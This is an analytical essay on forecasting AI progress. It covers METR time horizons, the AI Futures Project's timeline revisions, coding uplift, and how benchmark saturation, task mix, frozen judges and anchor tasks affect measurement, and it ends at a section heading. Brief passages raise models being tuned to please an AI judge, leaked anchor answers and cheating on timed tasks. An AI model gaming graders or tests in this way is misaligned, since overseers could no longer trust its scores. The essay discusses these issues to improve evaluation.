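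Other forecasters expected too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Greenblatt had in mind something like an eight-hour horizon by August, as labs scaled up reinforcement learning, but GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. By Greenblatt's count, the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress had sped up but without a very large jump.

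On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and extending the long-run trend to the end of the year gave somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra's median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, because the trend might have sped up. The 20th and 80th percentiles of the forecast were about 15 and 40 hours.

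METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The estimate was noisy, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

Cotra reasoned partly that long projects break down into shorter ones. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, other agents might divide a year's work and hand out the pieces, and the time horizon would then rise sharply. Cotra doubted this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

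Cotra's new guess may have been an overcorrection. The results that Kinniment and colleagues published in November reportedly put the best models at about 40 hours, or a working week, which is at the top of Cotra's January range and well short of 100 hours. So far the January forecast has been more accurate than the one that replaced it, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by November.

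Another argument from early 2026 was that progress had sped up but would slow again. Horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Proponents attributed this to reinforcement learning, which labs could expand without much more total computing power while it used only a small share. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds only 9% to the total training budget if it starts at 1% of that budget, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. They therefore expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, with horizons again doubling every seven months.

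By November 2026 there was no sign of this, as the reported doubling time was 3.6 months. The argument could still prove right in 2027. The source of growth it describes may already be running out, with the effect on the total hidden by larger pretraining runs or by AI's help with research.

### Predictions of how much AI speeds up research

Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which describes the start of April, explains why the figure was so low. AI tools were making engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, but the overall speed-up was only about 1.15 to 1.2 because engineering is just one part of research and progress also depends on computing power.

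Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* turns this reasoning into a formula. If staff work L times as fast, then

overall speed-up = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

This resembles Cotra's calculation, with an exponent of 0.55 instead of the square root and better algorithms contributing two thirds of progress. Greenblatt's best guess for L was about 1.55, which gives an overall speed-up of 1.18.

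METR's central figures for Anthropic imply that by October, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. By the same formula, staff would have to be working about 3.7 times as fast. Either AI's help grew enormously in six months, or the April estimate was too low, or METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the total acceleration were only 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be 1.24-fold, which is inside Greenblatt's range. The forecast was probably too low, but METR's evidence doesn't rule it out.

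### How the AI Futures Project turns trends into dates

The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, publishes the most detailed forecasts of this kind. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027.

The Project's model relates a measured trend, such as the time horizon, to "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for software improvements that get more out of it. A forecaster then chooses the point on the trend that would count as a milestone, such as the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model simulates the growth of effective compute, including the extra growth from AI helping with research, and records when it reaches the level that corresponds to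 the chosen point. Thousands of runs with different assumptions would give a spread of dates.

Forecasters have to judge what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, because nobody knows. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, concedes that any finite horizon might be too short. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon, measured at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With the four-month doubling time he assumed, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

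In August, the team therefore gave the most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simple version, uplift minus 1 doubles every T months, so

months to the milestone = T × log₂( (uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1) )

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now and 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. The table shows how changing one of these numbers changes the date.

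| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Milestone needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The largest differences come from estimates of today's uplift, which ought to be the easiest number to measure. The lower bound comes from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The doubling time is also partly a guess. Anthropic's surveys implied about two months, or 3.5 months after correcting for Mythos's unusual strength, but Kokotajlo chose five, partly deferring to colleagues who felt that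 uplift was growing more slowly.

Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on the time horizon, uplift and company revenue all gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because one person chose the assumptions for all three. The team admits it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views.

The forecasters also adjust the model's answer by hand. An earlier version predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Eli Lifland chose a median of 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In August 2026, Lifland thought 2030 looked more accurate, but three months later expected an even harder milestone in 2027.

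### Four revisions in under a year

| Published | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | Full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model | Less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2, 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland), about 1.5 years earlier than before | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 16, 2026 | Slightly earlier again | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
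| November 10, 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The dates in the table cover more than one milestone. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

The team published its first revision in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), and the press reported it as a delay. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and that the forecast was now "around 2030". Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of the delay. The team had shortened its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 months.

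The November revision was the largest. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated a figure of 1.7 from METR's report. They looked into why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

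They then forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulation runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and a later median when the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. The February 2027 result deserves the least weight, because it comes from the most extreme runs of a model that had just failed a test.

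The methods are also not independent. Most of them start from METR's estimate or from data that Anthropic published about itself, so an error in either source would affect several methods at once. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Cotra, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), wants "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

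The Project also grades *AI 2027* against events. In April it judged that the world was moving, on average, about 65% as fast as the scenario, and in August 70% to 90%. A critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts noted that by the Project's own estimate, AI's boost to software research had reached only 17% of the predicted level, while benchmark scores and data centre construction raised the average. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI-driven acceleration, previously the forecast's weakest measure, was five months ahead of the scenario, which made it the main evidence for the forecast.

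### The case for longer timelines

In a debate on November 27, 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The two sides disagree substantially about the next two years, but less than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest.

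Erdil has long argued that AI research depends on experiments and data as well as researchers, so automating the researchers would not be enough to set off runaway progress. Under Redwood Research's formula, if AI made staff 30 times as fast, overall progress would be 4.7 times as fast. Redwood also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 in the formula somewhat plausible, which would make progress 2.2 and 7.5 times as fast, respectively. If experiments are a tighter constraint than the formula allows, extra labour would soon stop helping at all.

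Evidence from real work also favours a longer wait. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. A fixed gap of that size would delay the scenario by only about two years, or fewer than seven doublings at four months each. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which matters more than its current size.

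If AI now succeeds 80% of the time on 16-minute tasks at OpenAI, as Naam estimates, the length of task it can do at that success rate must double 9.3 times to reach a working month. That would happen in late 2029 if the length doubles every four months, and in 2041 if it doubles every 19 months, the figure that the rough calculation from OpenAI's rates gave for 80% success. The 19-month figure is very uncertain, but a forecaster who trusts real work over benchmarks can arrive at a date like Erdil's without assuming that progress stops.

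The remaining work may also be harder to teach. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) found that poor judgement was the biggest obstacle to automating small research projects, and that judgement was improving much more slowly than other abilities.

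Finally, the recent acceleration may depend on spending that can't keep growing. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause at Anthropic, but other inputs, such as staff, remain possible causes.

Some evidence goes against parts of this case. The August update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgement, but only on tasks with checkable answers. The gap between tests and jobs may also narrow as tasks get longer. METR's newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff, mostly on short tasks, but someone new to a month-long project would spend a smaller share of it learning the background. The case is strongest for full automation of the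 economy and weaker for AI research that is easy to specify and check, where predicted slowdowns have so far not appeared.

### Errors that recur

The time-horizon forecasts are the easiest to compare, because their misses have a common unit.

| Forecast of the best 50% horizon | Predicted | Measured | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 line, for April 2026 | 4 hours | At least 16 hours | At least 2 doublings too low |
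| Greenblatt's fast scenario, for August 2025 | 8 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.8 doublings too high |
| Cotra in January 2026, for December | 24 hours | About 40 hours in November | 0.7 doublings too low |
| Cotra's revised guess, for December | Over 100 hours | About 40 hours in November | At least 1.3 doublings too high |

At four months per doubling, these misses equal roughly three to eight months of progress, which is a small error in a forecast for the 2030s but a large one in a forecast for next year.

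Measuring the growth rate over the wrong period caused more forecast error than assuming the rate was constant. METR's seven-month doubling time averaged the slow years before 2024 with the faster growth that followed. The constant doubling time of three to four months that Kwa guessed would have forecast growth well through 2026.

The rate changed because labs adopted a new training method, and a trend line can't show such a change in advance. Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of straight lines and accelerating curves is the most systematic study, and it is a good test of which curve describes the past. The accelerating curves mostly did better, but even they would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

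Forecasters who mistook a test's ceiling for a slowdown are harder to find. In the nearest case, a few commentators suggested that the old, slower pace had returned after the 80% horizon barely rose for some models in late 2025. Mythos Preview then reached four hours on the METR chart that Naam reproduces. In April, Greenblatt had expected the best internal models to be at just under two hours. The ceiling has mainly made forecasts harder to check. The interval for Mythos runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so predictions of 10 hours and 50 hours would both have looked right.

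Forecasters have misjudged the gap between test tasks and other work in both directions. *AI 2027* expected some gap but was still far too optimistic about real tasks. Greenblatt made the opposite mistake about large software projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt expected horizons on these to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but found they were about 20 times as long. This was one reason Greenblatt raised an estimate of the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

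### How memorable forecasts can mislead

These forecasts are all well known, often because the forecasters publicly changed their minds. Someone whose forecast quietly comes true has less reason to write about it, so this list probably makes forecasting look worse than it is. Selection can also make forecasters look better. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes an earlier essay by Kokotajlo as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the four years after it appeared. That success helped *AI 2027* find an audience, while similar essays that turned out wrong got less attention.

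The 2026 underestimates by Cotra, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project are also closer to one error than to three independent ones, because all three were watching the same few models, used much of the same data and read one another's work.

The results also depend on when the forecasts are checked, because a forecast with a distant date, such as a median of 2040, can't have failed yet. Anthropic has predicted AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields by early 2027, which is a few months away. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thought this about 6% likely.

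A fairer record would use questions that people answer before anyone knows which will be interesting, so that it includes the dull predictions as well as the memorable ones. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project invited readers to make such predictions about the year's benchmark scores, company revenues, AI uplift and public opinion.

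## How the cases compare and what a rise in score supports

These measures differ in what stays fixed, who grades the work and how high a score can go, but forecasters often compare them as if they tracked the same quantity.

| Measure | Tasks | Grader | Upper limit | Human reference | Who can check it | Main threat to comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Fixed within each version | Programs, with checks for cheating | About 16 hours on the January 2026 suite | Newcomers' times, or estimates | Anyone can redo the analysis, but some tasks are private | New tasks in each version |
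| OpenAI's pull-request test | Fixed | Hidden tests | 100%, less any broken tasks | The employee's accepted change | OpenAI | Grading fixes without reruns of old models |
| Epoch AI's test of its own jobs | Fixed within each round | People with a rubric | 100% | The standard for Epoch's staff | Epoch AI | Graders becoming stricter or more lenient |
| Anthropic's code-speedup test | Fixed | A timer and correctness checks | None known | 4× in four to eight hours | Anthropic | Changes in hardware, and cheating |
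| Anthropic's open-ended sessions | Change every month | A Claude model | 100% | None | Anthropic | Task mix and the judge |
| OpenAI's rates by task length | Change every month | An AI classifier | 100% | Estimated human time | OpenAI | Task mix and excluded sessions |
| Anthropic's capability index | Benchmarks come and go | Each benchmark's own | None, while harder benchmarks keep arriving | None | Anthropic, and METR during its review | Choice of benchmarks |

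The measures closest to daily work are the hardest for outsiders to check. Anyone can redo METR's analysis, but its tasks are tidier than a researcher's daily work. The two rates based on staff use cover real requests, and only the company that holds the sessions can recalculate them.

### How much a change in tasks can explain

An overall success rate is an average over the types of task people attempted, weighted by how common each type was:

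overall rate = Σ (share of tasks of type k × success rate on type k)

A more capable model, better tools, clearer requests and a more lenient judge all raise the success rates in this sum. A change in the mix of tasks changes only the shares.

Suppose a model solves 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and neither rate ever changes.

| Easy tasks as a share of all tasks | Overall success rate |
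|---|---|
| 10% | 26% |
| 40% | 44% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 93% | 76% |
| 100% | 80% |

A shift in the task mix raises the overall success rate by the change in the easy share times the gap between the success rates on easy and hard tasks. Raising the easy share from 10% to 40% therefore adds 0.30 × 60, or 18 points. For a mix shift alone to produce Anthropic's rise from 26% to 76%, the easy share would have to grow from 10% to 93%. No mix could lift the overall rate above 80%, the success rate on easy tasks.

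OpenAI's figures allow a similar check with real success rates. TechRadar reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, a gap of 54 points. If a tenth of all tasks shifted from writing inference and serving code to monitoring training runs, the overall rate would rise by about five points. Even with a shift between these two extremes, 43% of all tasks would have to move to produce the 23-point rise on two-to-four-hour tasks.

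A mix shift could therefore explain all of a five-point rise. It could explain a noticeable part of a 50-point rise, but not most of it unless staff were doing almost entirely different work. A mix shift can also hide progress. If a model improved from 80% to 95% on easy tasks and from 20% to 50% on hard ones, while the share of easy tasks fell from 40% to 10%, the overall rate would rise by only about 10 points.

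The mix of tasks and the success rates usually change together, and then the size of the mix effect depends on which success rates are used to calculate it. Suppose the easy share rises from 10% to 40%, while success rises from 80% to 95% on easy tasks and from 20% to 63% on hard ones. The overall rate rises from 26% to 76%. The change in mix adds 18 points at the old success rates but only 9.6 at the new ones, because the gap between easy and hard tasks has narrowed. Demographers face the same problem when they compare death rates in populations with different age structures, and one of their standard solutions is to average the two estimates. Here that attributes about 14 points to the mix and 36 to higher success on each type of task.

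### Separating the model from help and grading

Those 36 points would still partly reflect help from people and tools. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, people typically made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the subject. The success rate depends on both Claude and its user, so either can raise it.

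A language model judges whether each session succeeded, and *RSI Is the New AGI* notes that a language model also sorts the work by difficulty. A new version of the sorting model could move sessions between difficulty classes and change the success rate on open-ended work, even if the model judging success stayed the same.

A lab could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. The results below are hypothetical.

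| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| November's sessions, with November's judge | 26% |
| Same sessions, with May's judge | 30% |
| Same requests and model, with May's tools | 37% |
| Same requests and tools, with May's model | 65% |
| May's own sessions | 76% |

In this example, the judge accounts for 4 points, the tools for 7 and the model for 28. The remaining 11 points are the combined effect of the new tasks and any change in how people guide the agent. As with the mix shift, a different order of steps would divide the rise somewhat differently.

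Replaying a conversation is the difficult part. An engineer's second message in November depended on the agent's first reply, and a newer model would have replied differently. The lab could replay only the opening requests, which removes the engineer's later help, or pay someone to play the engineer. Either method would measure something slightly different from the published rate.

### Three ways to extend the same rise

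Even if better models caused the whole rise, a forecast of future scores would depend on the curve chosen to extend the trend. The following illustrations are not Anthropic's forecasts.

A straight-line projection adds 8.3 points a month, so it reaches 100% in about three months and then rises above it, which is impossible. If the log-odds grow at a constant pace instead, the rate never reaches 100%. The log-odds rose by 2.2 in six months, from −1.05 to 1.15, and another rise of that size would bring the rate to about 97%.

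| Date | Straight line | Constant growth in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1% | 10% |
| November 2025 | 26% | 26% |
| May 2026 | 76% | 76% |
| August 2026 | 100% | 90% |
| November 2026 | Impossible | 97% |
| May 2027 | Impossible | 99.6% |

The first row allows a partial test because Anthropic's earlier figures imply a rate of about 13% in August 2025. The log-odds curve is much closer to that rate than the straight line, but still somewhat too low.

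The 97% figure assumes that a perfect agent would score 100%. If one session in ten can never count as a success, perhaps because the engineer changes the goal halfway through, the same method predicts 89%. In its next-step experiment, Anthropic estimated a practical ceiling for the other models by having a model that could see the whole session write an ideal answer, then measuring how often the judge preferred it. A similar estimate for coding sessions would make any extrapolation of the 76% more useful.

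Constant growth in log-odds also produces an S-shaped curve in percentages. At the pace above, the rate gains about nine points a month when it is near 50% and only one point a month at 97%. Steep growth in the middle or flattening near the top is therefore not evidence that the pace of progress has changed.

The third method uses METR's time-horizon curve, which also predicts success on longer tasks. Besides the 76%, it needs two numbers from METR. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 imply that the log-odds of success fall by about 0.41 each time task length doubles, and the January suite gave a horizon doubling time of 131 days. At that rate, the horizon would double 1.39 times in six months, which would add 0.57 to the log-odds at every task length.

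| Task length, compared with a typical open-ended session in May | Success in May 2026 | Success in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 76% | 85% |
| 2 times as long | 68% | 79% |
| 4 times | 58% | 71% |
| 8 times | 48% | 62% |
| 16 times | 38% | 52% |

For tasks of the same length, this model predicts 85% success, while the log-odds curve predicts 97%, because METR's trend is slower than the rise in Anthropic's sessions. With a slope of 0.41, a gain of 2.2 in log-odds would require the time horizon to double about every five weeks. Either success falls more steeply with length in real sessions than on METR's tasks, or something besides the AI model's ability contributed to the rise.

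Fithian's analysis provides some support for using the same slope in both months. METR's curve predicted held-out results better when all AI systems shared one slope than when each had its own, on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. But Fithian also found that difficulty does not rise evenly with the time tasks take humans, so the table is less reliable for tasks longer than any yet tested.

### Why a score near the ceiling reveals little about harder tasks

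Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, which asks a model to rerun the code and data behind a published paper and confirm the results. Scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. A model with a near-perfect score can reproduce this kind of analysis, but the score doesn't show how close the model is to designing a good study.

The same problem arises even when the harder tasks are just longer versions of the old ones. Suppose a model succeeds on 97% of two-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and we cannot measure that with two-hour tasks alone.

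| Fall in log-odds per doubling of task length | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22 hours |
| 0.69 (as in the March figures from OpenAI) | 66 hours |
| 0.41 (as for Claude Opus 4.5) | 710 hours |

One score is compatible with a horizon of less than three working days or more than four working months. METR found a milder form of this problem as models saturated its suite. In March 2026 it corrected its fitting procedure, which lowered recent models' horizons more than older models' and so changed the slope of the trend.

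High scores are imprecise, too. In the statistical theory of tests, the information a task provides about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. That product is 0.25 at a 50% success rate, 0.16 at 20% or 80%, and 0.03 at 97%. A lab would need nearly nine tasks at 97% to learn as much as from one at 50%. For this reason, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps a task only if at least one of its reference models succeeds on it between 20% and 80% of the time.

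With 100 tasks and a score of 97%, the margin of error in log-odds is roughly 1.15. At the pace of Anthropic's rise, that equals about three months of progress in either direction. A lab in this position needs harder tasks and a way to connect scores on them to scores on the old tasks.

### Linking one version of a test to the next

Exam boards have the same problem when they replace questions every year but want a grade to keep its meaning. Their methods are called test equating. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that linking two versions of a test requires anchors, usually questions that appear in both versions or people who take both.

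Anchor tasks are the cheaper option. A lab carries over perhaps a fifth of the old set, uses those tasks to place a new model on the old scale, and then uses that model's results to estimate how hard the new tasks are. But errors in the anchors affect everything else. Suppose a model's true success rate on 20 anchor tasks is 50%, but the answers to five of them have leaked into its training data. It will score about 63%, and its ability will look 0.5 too high in log-odds. The lab will then overestimate how hard the new tasks are and overrate every later model that attempts them.

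Labs can look for such tasks by checking whether any have become easier relative to the rest. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages* (2026) does this for translated benchmarks. It takes the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages and uses them to align the scales. It then measures how far each remaining question has shifted:

shift of question j = change in difficulty of j − average change among the anchors

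A lab could compare generations of models instead of languages and investigate any task with an unusually large shift. But this detects only relative changes, so no task would stand out if all of them had leaked to the same extent.

Anchors also become too easy. A model that solves all of them has no clear position on the old scale, even if the lab protected the answers well. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* describes this weakness in its own anchor set and extends the scale by generating new tasks near such a model's limit. A long series therefore needs a chain of versions, each overlapping with the next, and errors accumulate with each link. If each link has an independent error of 0.2 in log-odds, four links have a combined error of about 0.4.

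### Running old models on new versions

The other kind of anchor suits AI testing much better than school exams. An exam board can rarely ask every pupil to answer every question, and a pupil who retakes a test may have learned something since. A lab can give all its stored models the same new tasks, and their abilities will not have changed since they were last tested.

In its January 2026 revision, METR produced new estimates for only 14 of 33 models (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to the software that ran them, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. Before the developer withdrew two models, METR tested them on the new tasks with its old software. A lab that keeps its own old models can still test them after withdrawing them from public use, which gives it an advantage over an outside evaluator.

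METR had changed both its tasks and its software, so it also ran three models under all four combinations of old and new tasks and software. This let it estimate the effect of each change separately.

| 50% horizon in minutes | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
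| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new software lowered the horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. Averaged over changing the tasks first and changing the software first, the new tasks raised o3's horizon by about 37% and the new software lowered it by about 8%. The margins of error are wide, but METR also compared results task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, neither change made much difference. Applying a single correction factor to all old scores would therefore have been wrong for at least some models.

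Reruns are expensive because each model attempts each task several times. At METR's current six runs per task, testing 14 models on 228 tasks takes about 19,000 runs. A lab can save money by rerunning only three or four models with widely spaced abilities, as long as the new tasks are neither trivial nor impossible for all of them.

### Keeping the grader and the conditions fixed

When work has no automatic test, a lab can keep the grader fixed by using one stored version of the judge model and its instructions for the whole series. The fixed judge may still grade new kinds of work less reliably, since an old judge may miss errors in code more sophisticated than anything it can write. Developers may also tune new models, deliberately or not, to produce work that the judge scores highly.

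People therefore need to check the frozen judge regularly, and the check requires more grading as models improve. The most important number is the share of failed sessions that the judge passes. At a 76% success rate, a random sample of 100 sessions contains only about 24 failures. If the judge passes a fifth of them, the margin of error on that share is 16 percentage points. To find 100 failures, people would have to grade about 420 sessions at a 76% success rate and more than 3,000 at 97%.

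Developers also adjust their models in response to the tests they see every week, and held-out tasks can help detect the effect. The lab sets aside some tasks, hides the results from the teams that train models, and compares the gains on the two sets. If a new model gains 20 points on the familiar tasks and 8 on the held-out ones, those adjustments may explain the 12-point difference. Reliably detecting a difference that size would take more than 100 tasks in each set, because with 100 the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points, even if the old and new models' results were moderately correlated. The held-out set also becomes slightly less useful each time somebody acts on its results.

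A series also needs a fixed allowance of computing power, because some agents now keep making progress for as long as they are allowed to run. On Epoch AI's podcast, the engineer Tom Adamczewski described MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must rebuild an existing program using its documentation and a working copy it can run, but not the source code. With up to about a billion tokens (the small units of text that models process), the best models at the time could not finish the hardest programs, which had around 100,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guessed that they would succeed with a larger allowance. If he is right, the same model could pass or fail depending on its allowance.

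A fixed budget keeps scores comparable but can make a series less relevant. If new models work best with ten times as many tokens, a limit from two years ago will understate what they do in practice. Token prices also change, so fixing the number of tokens produces a different series from fixing the number of dollars. It is probably best to report one series at the old budget and another at whatever budget people currently use, although this at least doubles the cost of testing.

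### How much harder the tasks should be

A test lasts longer if it starts well above what current models can do. At the pace of Anthropic's session rate, a model's success rate on a task rises from 20% to 80% in less than eight months. A task that takes two years to reach 80% would have to be so hard that today's model solves it about once in 1,650 attempts. If progress were half as fast, a task that today's model solves about 5% of the time would also take two years.

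A task that models almost never solve may be broken, so someone has to show that it can be done. For tasks that take weeks, showing this is the main expense.

MirrorCode reduces the cost by using existing programs, from utilities of a few lines to projects with millions. Each original program shows that the task is possible, and solutions are graded by comparing their outputs with the original's. Even so, before Epoch released the benchmark, models had saturated many of the tasks that Adamczewski created early in the project. Nobody timed people on the tasks, and Adamczewski says the estimate that one 16,000-line program would take an engineer several weeks is extremely speculative.

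Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, recommends trying a few of the hardest planned tasks on current models before building the rest. If the models solve them, the developers have lost days of work instead of months. A carefully made test can still last for years. Burnham gives the example of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that experts wrote and reviewed in late 2023, and says it lasted about two years.

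A lab could combine these methods by keeping tasks at several levels of difficulty, from those current models usually solve to those they almost never solve. As the lower levels saturate, the next ones become informative, and the lab can link scores across levels using models that partly solve both. This works only for tasks that differ mainly in size. Nobody has an equivalent way to make a research decision ten times as hard while keeping it the same kind of decision.

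### Extrapolations that the evidence supports

Extrapolation is safest over a few months, for the same type of task measured in the same way. We can test one extrapolation with the index that Ho and colleagues published in 2025. They scored GPT-5, released in August of that year, at 2.65, which their formula converts to a horizon of about three hours. Extending their trend by 15 months gives about 38 hours in November 2026. In METR's latest tests, the best models reportedly had a horizon of a working week, which is close to that estimate.

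Such a close match is partly luck. Ho and colleagues estimate progress at 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, and that range alone would allow a horizon of anywhere from 24 to 66 hours. METR also changed its tasks in the meantime. Ho and colleagues' extrapolation to October 2028 gives a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. That twelvefold range does not account for a possible change in the trend.

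A growth rate is usually safer to extrapolate than a level, because ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that errors in the human completion times affect METR's doubling time much less than its horizons. A reader can therefore be more confident that next spring's models will handle tasks several times as long as this year's models can than that they will handle an 80-hour task.

Agreement between measures is stronger evidence when they are likely to err in different ways. Two rates from the same AI judge could both rise because the judge changed. OpenAI's classifier labeled 72% of technical questions as successfully answered by agents, and OpenAI's September report gives other signs of this success that don't depend on an AI's verdict. Fewer researchers were attending the office hours where several teams helped with experiments, and one team had stopped holding them. Posts to a main support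 channel also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel they had moved to. This evidence supports a forecast that agents will answer more of these questions, but not a forecast about how well they will write serving code.

### From tasks to jobs

Inferring performance on whole jobs from task scores requires an argument about how the tasks fit together. Suppose a project succeeds only if all 20 of its sessions succeed, their outcomes are independent, and failures can't be corrected. At a 76% session success rate, the project would succeed 0.4% of the time, and at 97%, it would succeed 54% of the time. The last few points on a saturating score can therefore matter more in practice than the 50 points before them. But a session success rate doesn't account for people noticing and repairing failures, or for the possibility that a project may fail because its aim was wrong even if every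 session went well.

One of Anthropic's experiments came closer to testing a whole job. Its agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and designed every experiment themselves. Anthropic scored the results on a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the performance of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

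This result is stronger evidence about research than any number of bug fixes, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases. Anyone arguing that agents could take over the researchers' jobs would have to show that agents can also choose such problems and recognise when a good score will not transfer.

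The same step is missing in the evidence from OpenAI. Infobae reports that for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the company's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas with OpenAI's agent Codex, and one credited it with key insights. That is a real change, but the evidence for it is a few people's accounts of one area of research, and no trend in task success predicts how quickly it will spread.

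Speeding up some tasks can also shift the delay to others. Anthropic found that as Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became a new bottleneck. To forecast how much faster the whole company will work, one therefore needs an estimate of how quickly review can improve, as well as a success rate for writing code.

### From one lab to the field

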